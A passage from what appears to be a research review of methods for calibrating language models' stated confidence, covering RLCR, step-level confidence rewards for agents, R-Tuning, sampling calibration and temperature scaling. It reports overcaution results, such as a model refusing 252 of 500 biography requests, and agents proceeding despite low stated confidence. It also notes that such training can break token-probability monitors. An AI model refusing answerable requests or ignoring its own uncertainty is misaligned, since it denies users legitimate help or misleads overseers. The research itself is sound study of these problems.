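Damani and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, without supervised fine-tuning first and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their main training set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the needed ones. The model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence. The researchers also trained another copy with a reward for correctness alone, and then a separate classifier to predict when that copy was right.

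The table gives results on HotpotQA and average results on six unfamiliar sets of questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
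| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with a reward for correctness alone lowered the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA, apparently only because the model got more answers right. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values as in the table. On the unfamiliar questions, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error went up.

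RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the base model's error, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, averaging 21 points. The model could also still be highly confident in several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

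The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the other model for this analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics gave a less one-sided result. RLCR and the classifier both reached an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics problems, but the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Supervised fine-tuning before RLCR closed that gap but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The fine-tuning used 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

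Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that states 95% confidence nearly every time will seldom be rewarded for stating 40%, even when 40% would earn more. A preliminary stage of fine-tuning may help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on confidence statements spread over the whole scale before this kind of reinforcement learning. It reports that this made confidence less concentrated afterwards and more strongly correlated with accuracy.

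These methods improve verbalised confidence on single answers. An agent trained this way could still report 30% confidence and go ahead anyway, as the models that Wang and colleagues tested did, unless a program acts on the number for it. The reward is also hard to apply to individual steps of a long task, because there may be no known correct answers to check them against.

### Confidence in the outcome of a whole task

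Hathidara avoids the need for an answer key by scoring the confidence at every step against the final outcome. His agent makes six attempts at each task, and the environment reports which succeeded. If $Y_i$ is the outcome of attempt $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for the confidence stated at step $t$, the training signal for that step is

$$A_{i,t} = (Y_i - \bar Y) + (r_{i,t} - \bar r),$$

where the bars mark averages over the six attempts. Steps from successful attempts become more likely, and so do honest statements of confidence. The reward $r$ combines the Brier reward with a small bonus for writing the number in the right format and another for avoiding extreme or uniform confidence.

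He trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with four variants of this reward in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A control agent got the format bonus but no calibration reward.

| | Untrained | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642 to 0.700 |
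| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

Training cut calibration error by more than two thirds, with no clear loss of task success. Much of the improvement came from an overall drop in confidence toward the low success rate. Average confidence was 47.5% before training and between 8% and 16% after, while only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The trained agents' Brier scores, from 0.044 to 0.054, are about what a forecaster would get by predicting the average success rate at every step.

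The reward's design may cause some of the remaining error. One variant adds $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ to keep the stated confidence $c$ away from 0 and 1. When the true chance is $p$, this changes the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward from $c = p$ to $c = (p+0.2)/1.4$. For a true chance of 5%, that is about 18%. The agent trained with this variant stated 16% on average.

The agents also learned to distinguish tasks sooner, as their confidence partly predicted which tasks they would complete at the first step, before any feedback. Hathidara suggests that this happens because all six attempts at a task often end the same way, so the reward pushes confidence towards that outcome from the first step onwards without teaching the agent what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. None of the four rewards significantly improved within-task AUROC, though these comparisons used only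 7 to 13 tasks.

Even the gain in ranking tasks was modest. Over the first three steps, only one of the four improvements in between-task AUROC was statistically significant, and the control agent improved about as much as three of the calibrated ones. If an operator let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks where its early confidence was highest, it would succeed on about 35% to 36% of them with or without training. Selecting individual steps worked better. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% afterwards.

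In TextWorld, another text game, training raised success from 14.6% to 26.2%. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps also rose by 0.07 in paired comparisons, but it was still only about 0.51 after training, and the control experiment couldn't show whether the calibration reward had caused the gain. In WebShop, the shopping simulation, the agent succeeded so rarely that the live test was uninformative. The pooled AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld rose slightly, from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the difference included zero.

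A separate experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts, without letting it act. The gains in pooled AUROC look much larger there, but simple features such as step number and output length also predict success well.

| Pooled AUROC of | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
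| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with their effect removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token probabilities before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token probabilities after training | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

Some signal remains after removing the effect of position and length, so the model learned more than those two cues, although the WebShop figures rest on only about 20 successful steps. The last two rows measure confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. Before training, this measure predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three environments. After training, it was worse than chance in two of them. Training that improves one measure of confidence can therefore damage another, and a monitor that relies on token probabilities might stop working.

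The form of the confidence reward mattered little in this experiment. On the WebShop recordings, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping intervals. One form, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, encourages exaggeration but needn't change the ranking that AUROC measures.

This is the only trained repair discussed here with results from an agent acting over many steps. It improved the calibration of verbalised confidence in more than one environment, with separate training in each. The reward did not depend on whether the agent stopped or asked for help when its confidence was low, so the results don't show better behavioural calibration.

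### Demonstrations that match the model's knowledge

Developers can also keep training by imitation but change the demonstrations. Kang and colleagues reduced wrong answers by replacing the demonstrated answers a model didn't know with "I don't know". In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) instead kept every correct answer and added a statement of confidence. They had the pretrained model answer all the training questions, then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They then fine-tuned the model on the result.

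The R-Tuning experiments used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when a model is right on the answers it is most confident in. On subjects absent from training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On one set of factual questions, it raised the score from 64.1 to 77.3 with the largest model but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

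The R-Tuning models also declined 87% to 99% of questions that had no valid answer, such as those about invented concepts, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests contained only such questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

A variant of the method needs no answer key. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each training question ten times and added "I am unsure" to the half with the most varied answers. This raised the largest model's score on the factual questions from new subjects further, to 80.9. A model with ordinary fine-tuning scored only 69.1 when its confidence was measured by the agreement among ten answers to each test question. Training can apparently teach a model to express some of its semantic confidence in words, which avoids repeated sampling later.

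More recent work shows that learned caution generalises only partly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors with no such basis. Training a model to refuse generalised to new questions where its errors would have no such basis, but not reliably to questions where it recalled something related but wrong. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero, because its caution depended on the instruction rather than on whether it knew the answer.

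Caution also leads a model to leave out supported claims. The rewriting method in *Stick to What You Know* changed the demonstrations for a 4-billion-parameter model, removing about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. The resulting model refused 252 of 500 requests for short biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, and its supported claims fell from about 5,100 to 2,600. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a false claim does than a missing one.

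These methods improve behavioural calibration only in the choice between answering and declining, though R-Tuning also improves the calibration of stated confidence. They address Gao's mechanism most directly, because they remove the mismatch between what the demonstrator knew and what the model knows. But the new demonstrations fit only one model, and a stronger successor trained on them would learn to decline questions it could answer.

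None of these tests involved long tasks, where the right label would also change as the agent works. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) deals with a simpler case, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. The target is a refusal only if the model and documents together don't provide the answer. For an agent repairing software, the developers would have to work out what it could know after opening each file, and insert a check or a question wherever the demonstrator relied on information the agent wouldn't have.

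### Training a model to sample in the right proportions

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" to mean producing random outputs with the frequencies a user requests, for example when drawing a number from a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. They train models to do this, and state that it is not calibration of a model's confidence in being right.

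One version of calibration fine-tuning trains the model on numbers drawn from the requested distribution, using the ordinary log loss. The other uses the correct probability of every possible next token as the training target. If the possible outputs were 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit were a token, the target for an initial "1" would be 80%, and the target for a "2" after that "1" would be 62.5%.

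Across twelve models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution that were absent from training. The effect partly carried over to ordinary language. When asked for things like a random city, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave distinct answers 10.9% of the time before training and 49.1% after training with the version that used full token probabilities. The clearest drawback was worse arithmetic reasoning, and most of the smaller models also did worse on a combined test of general ability.

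The results show that imitation can teach a model to match frequencies, as the theory of log loss predicts. Matching frequencies wouldn't help the invoice clone, which already pays from each account in the right proportions but picks the account at random when it should ask. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test agents on long tasks either.

### Adjusting confidence after training

The easiest repair is to correct the model's output probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling, for example, worked for some of Anthropic's models after RLHF. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of examples. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers to each question, so the model's top answer and its accuracy stay the same.

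When every question has only two options, temperature scaling also preserves the order of confidence across questions, so it can't improve discrimination. With more options, the order can change. Suppose a model gives two options 60% and 40% on one question, and on another gives one option 65% and three others about 11.7% each. At a temperature of 2, its confidence in its top answers becomes 55% and 44% respectively, so it is now more confident on the first question.

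Most tokens in a reply carry no facts, and a single temperature that suits them may leave the model overconfident about names and dates. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore added a small network that chooses a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. They trained it on general instructions and answers. Where the model's most probable token was wrong, the target gave every token equal probability, which teaches the network to lower confidence there.

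The table shows the ECE of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters on three sets of questions unrelated to that training.

| | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| One temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| A temperature for each token | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |

The adjustment transferred well in this model, but less consistently in others. For a Qwen chat model, calibration error on TriviaQA fell only from 0.272 to 0.254. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, it fell from 0.150 to 0.061 on the same questions, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. The unchanged Brier score suggests that the adjusted confidences, though better calibrated, separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

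Xie and colleagues improved the calibration of token probabilities on question answering but didn't test long tasks. The nearest equivalent for agents comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who fitted a correction curve to a coding model's success estimates. The curve removed nearly all of the model's average overconfidence on 100 software repairs. Such a curve depends on the tasks it was fitted to. If an operator fits it while an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks, then moves the agent to easier work where it succeeds on 70%, and the agent keeps giving the same estimates, the corrected forecasts will be too low by 35 percentage points on average.
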